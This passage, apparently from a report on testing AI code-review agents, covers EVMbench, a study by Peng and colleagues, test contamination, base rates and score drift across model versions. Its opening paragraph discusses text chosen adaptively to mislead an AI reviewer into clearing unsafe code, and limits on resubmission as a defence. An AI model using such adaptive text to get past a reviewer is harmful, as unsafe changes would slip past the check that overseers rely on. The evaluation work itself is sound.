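The rule of three gives an upper limit on the false clearance rate only for cases similar to those tested, so adding more fixed texts sets no limit for text that somebody chooses because of how a particular reviewer responds. Test makers can have people or models adapt the text within a set number of attempts, but if none of them misleads the reviewer, the result shows only that those authors failed within that limit. A project can also reduce the risk by limiting resubmissions and sending a change to a person after the first security objection.

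### Private, fresh and repeated tests

Keeping cases private prevents models from learning the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the cases. OpenZeppelin could audit EVMbench only because it was public. A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent experts inspect the private cases. Building cases also takes a lot of computing. AWS says that generating and hardening its samples took tens of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process.

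Test cases that are new to current models may not be new to later ones, whose training data could include text about them. This applies to the attacks that Peng and colleagues collected, which were new to every model they tested. Test makers therefore need a steady supply of new cases, which usually means small test sets and results with wide margins of error.

Neither EVMbench nor the additional test by Peng and colleagues penalises false alarms, so a high score on either doesn't show how much useless work an agent would create. Testing at a realistic base rate also takes a lot of work. To test 100 flaws at a base rate of 2%, a team needs 4,900 safe cases and has to confirm that they are safe. Calculating the precision from the rates of missed flaws and false alarms takes less work, provided that the safe code in the suite resembles what the team actually reviews.

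A score can also become outdated when a developer updates the model. EVMbench reported a detection rate of 16.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Peng and colleagues measured 35.0% to 37.5% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score also depends on the program that runs the model. In five of six comparisons, the same model's detection rate was 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points higher in an open-source program than in one from a model developer. A team should therefore record the model version, the program and the settings with each score, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

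Each repetition also makes the suite's scores less reliable. If the team rewrites the reviewer's instructions after every test to catch the flaws it missed, the score will rise even if the reviewer does no better on new code. The team should reserve some case families that it never uses to adjust the reviewer, and replace them once it has seen their results.
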